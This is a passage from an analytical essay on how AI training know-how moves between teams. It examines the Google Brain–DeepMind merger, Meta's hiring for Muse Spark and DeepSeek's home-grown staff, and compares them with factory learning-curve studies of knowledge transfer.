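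The agents in Kirgis's experiments had good written criticism but misjudged which parts of it mattered, much as Collins and Thorne would expect. The speedrun results fit their account less well. Collins and Thorne argue that language models seem to get cleverer largely because people have written down more for them to learn from, but Prime Intellect's models mostly found the same ideas, and the best ones got better results by testing those ideas more carefully. This doesn't refute Collins and Thorne, because the newer models' training data may have included more about the contest. Together with Faraday's improvement, though, it suggests that a model can learn some of an experimenter's good habits without joining a group of experts. The evidence is much weaker for judgements that a model can't practise against a quick score, such as whether its answer to a delicate question is good enough.

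Two merging labs could test this on their own methods. They could ask one lab's agent to add a known improvement to the other lab's training code, giving it only the original code at first, then the logs, and finally the staff discussions. If the agent still failed, an engineer from the first lab could complete the work, and her changes would show what was missing from the files or what the agent had overlooked.

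## The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind

In April 2023 Google combined its two AI research groups, Google Brain in California and DeepMind in London, to form Google DeepMind. Both groups could already train large language models, so this is the closest real example of a merger between rival AI labs. But Google had owned both for about nine years, and they competed for chips and credit rather than for customers.

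### Nine years under one owner

*Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind* (Smith, 2023) reports that Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for $400 million and let it operate largely independently. Before the purchase, Jeff Dean, a senior Google engineer who later headed Brain, flew to London to inspect the company. After a day of half-hour talks, he asked to see the code. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had reviewed nearly all of it, opened the files Dean chose and explained the idea behind each one. Dean and Kavukcuoglu told this story in a May 2026 interview with the leaders of Google's Gemini models, transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. DeepMind had about 60 employees when Dean visited. By 2023 both Brain and DeepMind were many times larger, and probably no one person could have explained either group's code this way.

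Common ownership gave the two groups advantages that rival labs lack. Both could train on Google's own chips, and they had software in common. *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis's 2023 announcement of the merger, lists the training frameworks TensorFlow and JAX among the groups' collective achievements. Some people had also worked in both groups. Oriol Vinyals began at Brain, where he sat at Dean's desk while Dean wrote the code for their distillation project, and later led work on general-purpose models at DeepMind.

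Jeff Dean felt that Google had been "splitting our best ideas across different research teams that weren't really collaborating". He was helping to direct Brain's work on the language models PaLM and PaLM 2, while DeepMind built Gopher and Chinchilla. The Next Web described a rivalry between the groups, and The Information called the merger a "forced marriage" of teams whose philosophies sometimes conflicted. DeepMind's long delay in releasing the Gopher paper suggests that it was also cautious about publishing.

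Before the merger, no contract or competition law stopped a Brain engineer from asking someone at DeepMind how to rescue a failing run, but few people had much reason to ask because the groups had separate projects. The British laser builders similarly ignored Collins's news about their neighbours' progress. If rival labs came under one owner but kept separate projects, they might share little more than Brain and DeepMind did.

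### From two projects to one

After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, each Google group wanted to build its own competitor to GPT-4, OpenAI's next model. This would have taken enormous amounts of computing. An unnamed person familiar with the situation said the groups had "little choice but to work together", according to a report by The Information summarised in The Decoder's *Gemini*. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, later said in an interview that even Google did not have enough computing for two frontier projects (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*). Dean argued in a half-page internal memo that it was silly to divide the company's people and chips.

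The joint work began before the formal merger. Vinyals dates the start of Gemini to early 2023, and The Information reported that spring that the project had begun only weeks earlier. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) told staff on the day of the merger that the groups' leaders had been coordinating their efforts "over recent months". Less than a month later, Google announced at its developer conference that the first Gemini model was already in training, according to its later article about the model's name.

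The reorganisation continued long after the first model came out. Pichai's *Building for our AI future* announced in April 2024 that the model-building teams still in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind. Google had also spent the previous year unifying the teams that ran its machine-learning infrastructure. SiliconANGLE's *Google reshuffles product leadership team and two AI units* (2024) reports that the team behind the Gemini chatbot moved to Google DeepMind in October 2024, while other staff who worked on Google's voice assistant went to the devices division. Pichai expected the chatbot team's move to make post-training more efficient, according to AI News (2024).

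In March 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. The table shows time in months since the merger.

| Date | Event | Months after merger |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Joint work on Gemini begins | 1 to 3 before |
| 20 April 2023 | Google announces the merger | 0 |
| May 2023 | First Gemini model is in training | less than 1 |
| December 2023 | Google releases Gemini 1.0 | nearly 8 |
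| April 2024 | Remaining model-building teams move in | 12 |
| October 2024 | Chatbot team moves in | 18 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro leads Epoch's index | 23 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 briefly overtakes its rivals | 31 |
| August 2026 | Hassabis gives up the post of chief executive | 39 |

### Who led and what they kept

DeepMind's leaders got most of the management posts. Hassabis became chief executive of the new unit, and Kavukcuoglu led its research. Zoubin Ghahramani, from Brain, reported to Kavukcuoglu. A scientific board with members from both groups oversaw the direction of research. Dean became Google's chief scientist, reporting to Pichai, and took charge of the company's most important AI projects, beginning with Gemini.

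Dean and Vinyals were Gemini's first technical leads, one from each group. They had known each other for about ten years and had written code together. In Collins's study of the laser builders, nearly every successful transfer of know-how followed an existing connection like this one. Noam Shazeer, who had shared an office with Dean for over three years, later joined them. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel introduced Dean and Shazeer as two of Gemini's three co-leads. People at rival labs would also have friends at the other lab, but the labs might not have two leaders who had already worked so closely together.

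Dean also wrote code for Gemini, according to the report that The Decoder summarised. This probably helped, because someone who works on the code sees many faults that a manager who reads only weekly summaries would miss.

The leads have said more about the ideas they kept than about the craft of training. Dean traced three of Gemini's main features to Pathways, an earlier project he had helped steer. Pathways aimed to build one model that would perform many tasks, handle pictures and sound as well as text, and use only part of its network for each task. A DeepMind researcher could have understood all three from a short talk. In the 2026 interview, the leads did not discuss whose rules they had used to filter text, or whose judgement they had relied on to decide when to stop a bad run. An outsider would expect tacit knowledge in these decisions, so the interview is weak evidence about how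 much of it passed between the groups.

The leads said they settled disagreements by experiment. Researchers ran small tests and presented the results, then combined the changes that looked promising. Merged rivals could do the same without first deciding which lab's experts to trust. But small tests can miss problems that appear only in a long training run, as Hugging Face discovered with SmolLM3. Both sides also have to accept the test. Vinyals called evaluation "incredibly hard", partly because a model's scores have to match what users think of it.

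Distance made it harder to learn by watching. London is eight hours ahead of California, so people who work from nine to six in both offices overlap for only one hour a day. A London engineer who wanted to watch a Californian colleague deal with a loss spike would often have had to stay up late. Dean said the time difference was "never a recipe for easy collaboration", though he thought the teams had managed it very well. He said this in a video Google made for developers, where he was unlikely to dwell on failures.

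Employees who spoke to reporters anonymously were less positive. Bloomberg Businessweek interviewed about two dozen of them in June 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products*. Some researchers were frustrated by guidelines they felt management had forced on them, and two people described growing fatigue. These complaints concern lost freedom, not difficulty in using the other group's methods. Employees may have had that difficulty without mentioning it, since an engineer is more likely to complain to a reporter about management than about an unfamiliar data filter.

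### What eight months and twenty-three months measure

Gemini 1.0 came out nearly eight months after the merger, but work on the joint model had started one to three months before the merger, in early 2023, so it took roughly nine to eleven months in total. That is still fast for a very large model from two groups that had not been collaborating.

However, a model was in training within a month of the merger. If that run led to Gemini 1.0, as seems likely, the team must have settled most of the design in the first few months of joint work. It could have taken one group's recipe and added a few parts from the other, with the rest of the staff helping, without anyone having to learn everything the other group knew. Vinyals said one could argue that the first Gemini run was "fairly suboptimal" and that the team then improved the recipe.

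Some of the time also went to start-up work that any project needs. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, described the institute's Tülu 3 project in Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*. His team spent just over four months on post-training, building on its own earlier recipes. He estimated that a team already doing this work year-round would have finished about a month sooner. Starting up therefore took perhaps a quarter of the team's time, even though it was not working with an unfamiliar partner.

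Lambert also points out that a lab makes only a few large pretraining runs a year, so improvements have to wait for the next one. For example, if a DeepMind engineer had discovered in June 2023, with the main run already far along, that one of Brain's data filters worked better than her own, the team might not have been able to use it fully until the next model. A merged team may therefore need at least two generations of models to combine what both sides know, even if the staff learn quickly.

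The twenty-three months to Gemini 2.5 Pro were long enough for several generations, but much besides learning happened in that time. Pooling the chips would have helped even if neither group had taught the other anything. If Brain and DeepMind would otherwise have trained separate models, each with half of the available computing, a joint run would have twice as much as either. Under DeepMind's scaling rule, the best model size grows with the square root of the computing, so the joint model could have about 1.4 times as many weights and train on about 1.4 times as much text.

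Methods were also changing across the field. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which works through a problem before answering, appeared two months after DeepSeek published its recipe for training R1 to do the same. CMSWire credits Google's later rise partly to its consolidated computing and its own chips, which spared it the shortages that Nvidia's customers faced. Google co-founder Sergey Brin had also returned to work on Gemini. When a company takes the lead also depends on when its competitors release their models.

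Nobody knows how good the two groups' models would have been if they had stayed apart. Lambert thought that, among the leading labs, Google "took the longest to get it right", and he mentioned its reorganisations and muddled launches. He also listed politics among the reasons a training organisation can fail. Large organisations often have teams that protect their territory or insist that the final model include their work, whether or not it helps. A merger would give both labs' teams a strong reason to do this, because a team whose method is left out may fear for its future.

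The dates show that two experienced groups can release a joint model within a year when they share an owner and chips, but they don't show how long Brain and DeepMind took to learn each other's tacit knowledge.

### London and Mountain View after three years

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis became chairman of Google DeepMind and handed its daily management to Kavukcuoglu. Some staff still saw the lab as divided between London and Google's headquarters in Mountain View. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three unnamed DeepMind engineers said the change moved power to California. A Google spokesperson denied this and said much of the leadership would stay in London.

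Kavukcuoglu came from DeepMind and had moved to California only the year before, so this was not simply a victory for Brain. Staff may identify more with their office and colleagues than with their pre-merger lab. But the dispute suggests that three years of joint work had not removed the old division, even if it had changed who was on which side.

Gemini 3.5 Pro had also missed three release deadlines by August, and three engineers told Nolan that Google had given coding too little priority. CTech's *Sergey Brin is pushing Google to go all in on Gemini* carries a Reuters report in which two unnamed sources attributed coding's lack of resources to limited computing power and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders. Four said that bureaucracy had slowed releases. Google declined to comment on those claims.

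None of these people blamed a lack of know-how in either of the original groups. If their accounts are right, the lab could have built a better coding model sooner but chose to use its chips for other things. Disagreements about priorities can therefore delay a merged lab long after its engineers have learned to work together. A few employees gave these accounts during an upheaval in which some of them may have lost influence.

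By then Gemini's three technical leads had all left. In one week in June, Shazeer went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate from the London office, went to Anthropic. Dean and Vinyals left in August to start a company together. Employees told Nolan that people were leaving because rivals offered a great deal of money and shares that might soon become very valuable, and because they were frustrated at being behind. Employees also complained of burnout, and one engineer had been working 60-hour weeks for a long time.

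These reasons have little to do with the merger, but departures still limit how long its gains last. Dean and Vinyals knew how both groups worked, which is much of what Benjamin Sims called transactional knowledge. If a merged lab needs two or three years to combine its methods, some of the people it depends on will probably leave before it finishes. Having several people who can explain each side to the other would be safer.

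### How a merger of rivals would differ

Two rival companies could not work together for months before a formal merger, as Brain and DeepMind did. Competition law generally requires competitors to stay separate until a merger is complete and restricts what secrets they may exchange. Companies often appoint a small "clean team" to study confidential information from both sides beforehand. Its members are usually outsiders or staff who do not work on the competing products, so they cannot use the secrets if the deal falls through. Such a team could count chips and compare budgets, but it would be poor at passing on tacit knowledge about training. A government that directed a merger could perhaps lift these restrictions and let engineers start working together earlier.

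The labs might also use different chips and software. In *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), Shawn Wang, a podcast host who covers AI engineering, was asked what a spy could learn from OpenAI's files and e-mails. He said that expertise in running huge clusters might be "very specific to their setup". If one lab trains on Google's chips and the other on Nvidia's, engineers would have to rewrite and retest much of the code that splits a model across machines. They would also struggle to use both kinds of chip in one training run, so the merged lab might have to keep two large projects going for a while. It would then miss the gain that had persuaded Google to merge its groups.

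Post-training recipes may not transfer easily between models either. Lambert found it harder to apply his team's methods to a different pretrained model than to a larger model of the same kind. A merged lab would face this difficulty when it applied one team's recipe to the other team's model.

When Google Brain and DeepMind merged in 2023, Pichai was already in charge of both and could decide who would lead the combined group. Rival companies would have to negotiate who would lead a merged lab and how much each company's shares were worth. Unhappy staff could take their skills to any lab outside the merger, though they would have fewer places to go if it included every leading lab.

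On the other hand, rival labs in 2026 probably have more similar methods than their secrecy suggests. Researchers talk to friends at other companies, and Schneider and Hauser's guests pointed out that California lets people move freely to competitors, bringing what they have learned. OpenAI now has one of Gemini's former leads, so some of its staff could explain Google's habits on the first day. The open recipes for reinforcement learning also give labs a common starting point that Brain and DeepMind lacked in 2023.

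Google's merger was urgent. The company had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, and Kavukcuoglu recalled that both groups had acted quickly because everyone saw the need. Even greater urgency could make managers and staff more willing to give up their own projects, or it might only make people copy whichever recipe was ready first. If the labs instead merged to end their race, as in Altman's reported "Demis plan", they could take the time to train the same model by both methods and find out why the results differed.

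## Meta's recruited team and DeepSeek's home-grown one

When Google merged Brain and DeepMind, it combined two complete groups with all their code and data. A lab that hires individual researchers away from its rivals gets their memories and judgement, but they have to leave their files behind. Meta hired this way in the summer of 2025, after a disappointing model. DeepSeek, the company behind R1, relied mostly on people who had studied and worked in China, and few if any seem to have come from the leading American labs.

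### Llama 4 and the hiring that followed

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. The company had plenty of chips, and its engineers had already trained the largest Llama 3 model with few loss spikes. Even so, critics widely dismissed Llama 4 as a dud (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). Meta later admitted that some of its published test scores came from special versions of the model that it had never released. The released version did worse. A former Meta executive denied a further allegation that the company had trained the model on test questions (Fortune, 2026).

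Llama 4 also answered immediately, without first reasoning through the problem. DeepSeek did not publish its recipe for training a model to reason until January, which may have been too late for Meta to use it. Llama 4's weakness is therefore poor evidence that Meta specifically lacked tacit knowledge. It does show that a rich company with a huge number of chips and an experienced pretraining team can still fall behind.

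In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. It made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer and put him in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Wang and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Kahn reports that some pay packages reached hundreds of millions of dollars, including shares. Sam Altman claimed that Meta had offered OpenAI's staff bonuses of more than $100 million, according to StartupCafe's *Meta (Facebook) lansează primul model AI al laboratorului de „superinteligență”*.

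By Ben Cottier's figures, a team replicating GPT-3 could make up for modest experience with $8 million of computing. Meta was reportedly offering individual researchers more than ten times that amount, but it wanted to build a new model rather than replicate an old one. High pay is also weak evidence of what the recruits knew, because hiring a rival's best researcher slows the rival down, and Meta may have overpaid.

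### What a recruit may bring

American law lets an engineer take her general skills to a new employer, but not the old employer's code, documents or other trade secrets. A trade secret does not have to be written down, so a particular setting she remembers can count as one.

The hiring lab's own responsibility is harder to establish, as Elon Musk's company xAI found when it sued OpenAI in September 2025. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI. xAI's amended complaint eventually relied on a recruiting presentation in which an engineer had allegedly disclosed xAI's reinforcement learning techniques. Lin dismissed that version on 15 June and did not allow another, according to Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*. Bloomberg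 Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reports that she considered it routine to ask a candidate about past projects. According to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later*, she also held that a company does not unlawfully acquire a secret just by listening while a candidate volunteers it, though the candidate may be liable.

The ruling may not last. By late July xAI had taken the case to a federal appeals court, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. Apple has also sued OpenAI, alleging that a former Apple engineer kept a company laptop, got into its network after he left and downloaded confidential files.

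Meta's recruits therefore give a fairly good idea of what people can carry without files. But the law does not separate tacit from explicit knowledge. Someone who remembers that her old lab wasted two months on a certain data filter is unlikely to suggest it at the new one. That knowledge is explicit, since she could state it in one sentence, but it would be hard to prove where her advice came from. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* is about the difficulty of proving that a rival has used stolen training secrets. Meta may have gained as much from such remembered facts as from its recruits' judgement.

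### Nine months to Muse Spark

Meta released Muse Spark, the new unit's first model, on 8 April 2026, a year after Llama 4 and about ten months after the Scale AI deal. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Meta had spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining stack, with changes to model architecture, optimisation and data selection. Meta also built a new system for reinforcement learning. Its previous models had all answered instantly, so much of this work was new to the company.

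The company claims that the new recipe needs less than a tenth of the computing to do as well as Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model. To measure this, Meta trained a series of small models, fitted a scaling law to them, and compared how much computing the two recipes needed for the same performance:

gain = C(old recipe) / C(new recipe) > 10

If this is right, Meta would have needed more than ten times as many chips to get the same improvement from the old recipe in the same time. That makes know-how look more valuable than almost any hardware purchase. But the figure comes from Meta, and good teams have drawn wrong conclusions before from scaling laws fitted to small models. The whole field had also learned a lot in that year. If public progress alone would have reduced the computing needed by a factor of three, Meta's staff, old and new, would account for a further factor of a little over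 three.

Meta also reports that its reinforcement learning improved the model smoothly, although such training is often unstable. It tracked how often the model solved a problem in a single attempt and how often at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. When a model's attempts become too similar, a problem DAPO reports, the single-attempt rate can rise while the 16-attempt rate stalls. Both rose steadily for Muse Spark. Meta published the curves but not the training settings, so an outsider can't tell whether the recruits brought a better method or Meta's engineers found one by trial and error.

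Muse Spark's strengths suggest that a company can buy some kinds of judgement from people outside the AI field. More than 1,000 physicians helped Meta choose and prepare health data, and in Meta's own tests the model beat all its rivals on a difficult health benchmark. Meta admitted that the model was weaker at coding and long agentic tasks. Its recruits presumably knew something about both, but a new team cannot develop every capability at once.

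Meta made the first model small on purpose. Under what it calls a "scaling ladder", the company confirms its methods on each model before training a larger one. Recruits from different labs could also use the small model to settle their disagreements, as Gemini's leads did with small tests.

### How Muse Spark ranked

After the trouble with Llama 4's scores, independent tests matter more than Meta's own. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, got early access to Muse Spark. The company's *Muse Spark* (2026) gives the model a score of 52 on its index, in fourth place behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. *Life After Llama* reports that Gemini and GPT-5.4 both scored 57, five points ahead of Meta's model.

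Three more versions followed within five months. Artificial Analysis revised its index during that time, so the table gives scores from two editions, and only scores in the same column are comparable. The August scores come from OODA Loop's *Muse Spark 1.2* and the September ones from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026).

| Model | Released in 2026 | August edition | September edition |
|---|---|---|---|
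| Muse Spark 1.0 | April | 43 | – |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July | 51 | 53 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August | 54 | 57 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September | – | 61 |

A stronger setting of version 1.3, which only Meta's partners could use, scored 62. On 2 September only Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 were ahead of it. Meta's recruited team needed about ten months to produce a competitive model and almost fifteen to get close to the top. The second figure is probably the better estimate for a lab that wants to catch up fully, though rankings at the top change every few weeks.

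The July version improved most where Meta had admitted weakness. Its score on a set of coding tests rose from 59 to 71, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). People liked it too. On Text Arena, where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote them, it came sixth with a rating of 1,490, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. The top model had 1,505. On the usual formula for such ratings, the better model's expected share of wins is

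1 / (1 + 10^(−15/400)) ≈ 0.52

so people would have preferred the leader only about 52 times in 100. This counts against the suspicion that Meta had again tuned its models mainly for published tests.

Fortune reports that Meta's staff felt "whiplashed" that year as Wang and Zuckerberg rebuilt the team. In March 2026, before the first Muse model was out, Meta set up another AI engineering organisation under a different executive to supply data for improving its models. Many observers thought Zuckerberg was hedging his bets on Wang. Before Muse Spark, Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the long gaps between Meta's releases suggested it was still looking for a culture that made full use of its talent. He thought that good training organisations let information flow upwards from the people who see the experiments, and that leaders do harm when they impose technical decisions the experiments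 don't support. If this was Meta's problem, the new managers may have helped as much as the new researchers.

Meta's recruits had a harder start than the staff of merged labs would have. They came from several companies, so many had never worked together, and they had to write code that a merger would have given them on the first day. In other ways their start was easier, because Meta could choose whom to hire, everyone it hired had chosen to join, and its existing staff already knew its machines. The nine months include all of this as well as the ordinary work of training a model, so the recruits probably spent much less time than that passing on their knowledge.

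### Where DeepSeek's researchers had worked

DeepSeek began in 2023, and by January 2025 its R1 model had alarmed American investors. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a study for the Hoover Institution, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked at where the 223 people credited on the company's first five papers had trained and worked. They found past or present affiliations for 201 of them. Of these, 111 (55 per cent) had only ever been at Chinese institutions, and 49 (24 per cent) had spent time at an American one, most of them for a single year.

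The American institutions were mostly universities. Zegart and Johnston list one affiliation with Google and none with OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. A researcher can learn a great deal about machine learning in a year at an American university, but she is unlikely to learn there how OpenAI filters its training text.

Zegart and Johnston used OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications that records where people worked only if they published from there, so it would miss an engineer who spent two years at OpenAI without publishing. It can also confuse people with the same name, which may explain why the American list includes a children's hospital, a fuel-cell company and three drug companies. The 223 people were not all researchers. The paper on DeepSeek's V3 model lists 30 people who prepared data and 17 who worked on business and compliance. The study is therefore good evidence that DeepSeek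 did not hire many published researchers from the leading American labs, but it can't rule out a few important hires.

By June 2026 the Hoover Institution had extended the study to seven papers and 356 people, and the pattern held. Of the 271 people with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 per cent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. In both versions of the study, a core of 31 people had worked on every paper. This continuity may have helped DeepSeek, since people who train one model together remember their mistakes when they start the next. Meta's new unit had no such core at first.

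DeepSeek's home-grown team included experienced researchers. The median DeepSeek author in the 2025 study had 249 citations, against 338 for the authors credited on OpenAI's o1 model, and DeepSeek's median was slightly higher on a measure of steady academic output. But citations measure academic research, and a widely cited scientist may never have dealt with a loss spike. DeepSeek may also have hired some people who had learned to train large models at other Chinese companies, whose careers the study would still count as purely Chinese.

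### How DeepSeek built up experience

DeepSeek's papers describe a series of increasingly large models. The table gives estimates of the compute for each final training run, using C = 6ND, where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens.

| Model | Paper | Weights used per token | Training text | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM | January 2024 | 67 billion (all) | 2 trillion tokens | 0.8 × 10²⁴ |
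| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 21 billion of 236 billion | 8.1 trillion tokens | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion of 671 billion | 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

The total number of weights in DeepSeek's models grew tenfold in eleven months, but training compute grew only about fourfold. The team switched to a new architecture for V2 while barely increasing compute, then tripled compute for V3 while keeping an architecture it had already tested. A team that changes one big thing at a time can more easily tell what caused a problem, so it needs less instinct from having seen similar failures elsewhere.

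DeepSeek also ran its own basic experiments. When its first paper came out, no one had explained why OpenAI's and DeepMind's scaling laws conflicted. DeepSeek's researchers complained that the conflict cast "a dark cloud" over the subject, and they worked out their own scaling rules before training their larger model. A recruit from either lab might have saved them some of this work, or might have confidently given them the wrong answer.

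By V3, DeepSeek's team could evidently run a large training job. DeepSeek reports that the run had no irrecoverable loss spikes and that the team never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint. Three years earlier, the OPT-175B team had struggled with both problems on a run that needed about an eighth of the compute. DeepSeek could read OPT's logbook and many later reports, so it did not have to rediscover everything. Still, it completed this run less than two years after its founding.

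Reinventing know-how was expensive. DeepSeek reported a cost of about $6 million for V3, but this covered only the final training run. Zegart and Johnston cite expert estimates that put total computing costs closer to half a billion dollars. If those are right, most of the money went on hardware, experiments and earlier models. Lambert estimates that advancing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work, and DeepSeek did some of each.

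### Borrowed progress and the four-month lag

DeepSeek may have reinvented less than it seems to have. It had the published methods of Meta, Google and many universities. OpenAI has also accused it of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, although outsiders can't easily check this or tell how much it would have helped. Training on another model's outputs, known as distillation, does work, as the small models trained on R1's answers showed. A lab that does this picks up some of another lab's judgement about what a good answer looks like without meeting anyone who works there.

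This objection is a good reason not to treat DeepSeek as a team that started from nothing. But DeepSeek could not have learned from a rival model's answers how to split 671 billion weights across thousands of chips or keep their training stable. The objection also applies to Meta. Muse Spark's team could read DeepSeek's recipe for reasoning and a year of improvements to it, so some of its progress would have come without any recruits.

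Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. Most developers of open models lack the closed labs' files, and many have fewer chips. If all their disadvantages together set them back only about four months, a lack of tacit knowledge alone probably sets them back no more than that. This is a rough upper limit on how long any kind of advantage lasts, and it has several weaknesses. Training on closed models' outputs may shorten the lag. A closed lab may also have a better model in-house for months before releasing it, as DeepMind did with Gopher. And followers can stay four months behind for years while the leaders keep improving, so the lag doesn't show how long catching up would take.

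Open models also no longer come only from outsiders. On 15 October 2026 Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which it claims is the most capable US open-weight model to date (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). The model has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion for each token. Staff recruited from closed labs presumably helped to build it, so a shorter lag in future could partly reflect know-how that moved with people.

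These were not controlled experiments, but they show that money, chips and a team that had trained several large models were not enough for Meta in early 2025. They also show that a lab could train a model like OpenAI's or Google's without hiring from either, because DeepSeek's staff learned by building one model after another. Meta took ten to fifteen months from its first big hires, and DeepSeek took between one and two years from its founding. Two merged labs would have both the people and the files, so they should be faster than either company. If the merger drove away many of the people, DeepSeek's record suggests that those who remained could relearn the missing skills if enough of them stayed together for the next few models.

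## Factories that copied a working process: Intel and a truck plant

Meta and DeepSeek publish finished models but few of their failed runs, so outsiders can't measure how fast their teams learned. Factories, by contrast, make thousands of copies of the same product and count the faults in each one. Economists use these records to estimate how much one team's experience helps another.

### The learning curve and the transfer fraction

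A factory usually makes fewer mistakes as it gains experience with a product, improving quickly at first and then more slowly. This pattern is called the learning curve. For a car plant, a common formula for it is

y = A × E^(−b)

where y is the number of defects per car, E is the number of cars built so far, and A and b are constants that researchers estimate from the records. If b is 0.3, defects halve each time E grows tenfold. Services have learning curves too. Darr, Argote and Epple, in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, followed 36 pizza stores for a year and a half and found that unit costs fell as the stores gained experience.

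A second plant may benefit from what the first has learned. Its available experience is then its own output, q₂, plus some share of the first plant's output, q₁:

E₂ = q₂ + θ × q₁

The share θ is the transfer fraction. Suppose the first plant has built 10,000 cars and is down to 10 defects per car, while the second has built 100. With b = 0.3 and A = 160, the second plant's results are as follows.

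| Transfer fraction | Experience available | Defects per car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 cars | 40 |
| 0.5 | 5,100 cars | 12 |
| 1 | 10,100 cars | 10 |

Half of the first plant's experience closes more than 90 per cent of the gap in defects, and even a tenth would bring the new plant down to about 20 defects. A new team can therefore get most of the benefit from only part of another team's experience, and can appear to have nearly caught up while still lacking half of it.

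Two leading AI labs would be more like two plants that have each built 10,000 cars. If all of their experience transferred, each plant would have the experience of 20,000 cars, and defects would fall from 10 to about 8. If half transferred, defects would fall to about 9. By this formula, equally experienced labs gain little from each other, even if they share everything. But the formula treats all experience as interchangeable. If one lab is much better at pretraining and the other at reinforcement learning, each could gain a good deal more.

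### A second shift on the same machines

Epple, Argote and Murphy (1996), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Microstructure of Knowledge Acquisition and Transfer*, studied a truck plant that added a second shift. They asked how much of the first shift's knowledge the second started with, whether the two shifts kept learning from each other, and whether the plant lost knowledge over time. Both shifts used the same machines, so if the machines held all of the plant's knowledge, the new shift would have it on the first day, even if its workers were inexperienced.

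Levitt, List and Syverson note in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (2012) that learning did pass between the shifts. They got a similar result at a car plant, where they had records of several hundred operations on each of nearly 200,000 cars. The plant had just redesigned its car and reorganised its assembly line, so its workers were almost starting over. Defects fell from about 70 per car to about 20 in eight weeks, then to about 10 over the rest of the year. The estimate of b was close to 0.3.

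The second shift began seven weeks after the first. Its workers were new and trained by watching the first shift at their stations for a week. They produced slightly fewer defects than the first shift from the start, and 5 to 10 per cent fewer on average over the year. If the transfer fraction had been 0.5, the new shift should have started with about 23 per cent more defects than the first, so the fraction was probably well above 0.5.

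Levitt and colleagues also tried to estimate a transfer fraction for the period when both shifts were running, but couldn't get a precise answer. The two shifts' output rose together, so they could not tell whose experience was helping whom. Researchers studying two merged labs would have the same trouble once the teams were working side by side.

The second shift succeeded even though, according to Chad Syverson of the Chicago Booth business school, its workers were probably less experienced on average because people with seniority mostly choose the day shift. The first shift had worked in teams, each responsible for five consecutive operations. The teams noted problems on whiteboards, and the plant built the solutions into the production process before the second shift arrived. The new workers could follow the improved process without knowing which mistakes had led to it.

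The plant's other records also suggest that much of the knowledge was outside the workers' heads. Stations with many defects by day tended to have many at night too, although different people worked there. Bad parts could have caused some of this. Reducing absences to the level of the plant's better weeks would have lowered defects by only about 1 per cent. But teammates rotated through one another's jobs, so someone could usually cover for a missing colleague. The small effect of absences therefore doesn't show what would have happened if a third of the workforce had left for a competitor.

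Helping the second shift seems to have increased defects on the first. During the three weeks when the new shift was building up its output, the first shift had about 15 per cent more defects than expected from its experience, though the effect was statistically significant only in the daily figures. The plant may have moved people who normally fixed the first shift's problems to the second.

At another plant, which added a second shift several months into production, transfer between shifts was substantial but incomplete, so some of the knowledge can't have been in the machines. In three Bangladeshi garment factories with more than 200 production lines, improvements spread much less between lines that were far apart, while the complexity of the garment made little difference. The car plant's two shifts worked at the same stations. To get similar conditions, a merged AI lab would have to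 let one team run the other's training stack on the other's chips, at least at first.

### A new model on the same line

The car plant had much more trouble with new products than with new people. Seventeen weeks after the first model went into production, the plant added a second one built on the same platform, with a similar frame and engine. By then it had cut defects on the first model by 85 per cent. The second model's defect rate still started high, though lower than the first model's had, and took four weeks to fall to the first model's current level.

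The plant added a third model 13 weeks later, a specialised version of the first. It never caught up with the other two, and in the last twelve weeks of the year it averaged about 16 defects per car while they averaged about 8. It also set back work on the first model, whose defects rose by almost 30 per cent while the plant was starting production of the third.

Egelman, Epple and colleagues similarly found that knowledge at another manufacturer passed from older to newer generations of its main product family, but they saw no significant transfer between that family and the company's other products. Extensive customization for individual buyers also lowered productivity.

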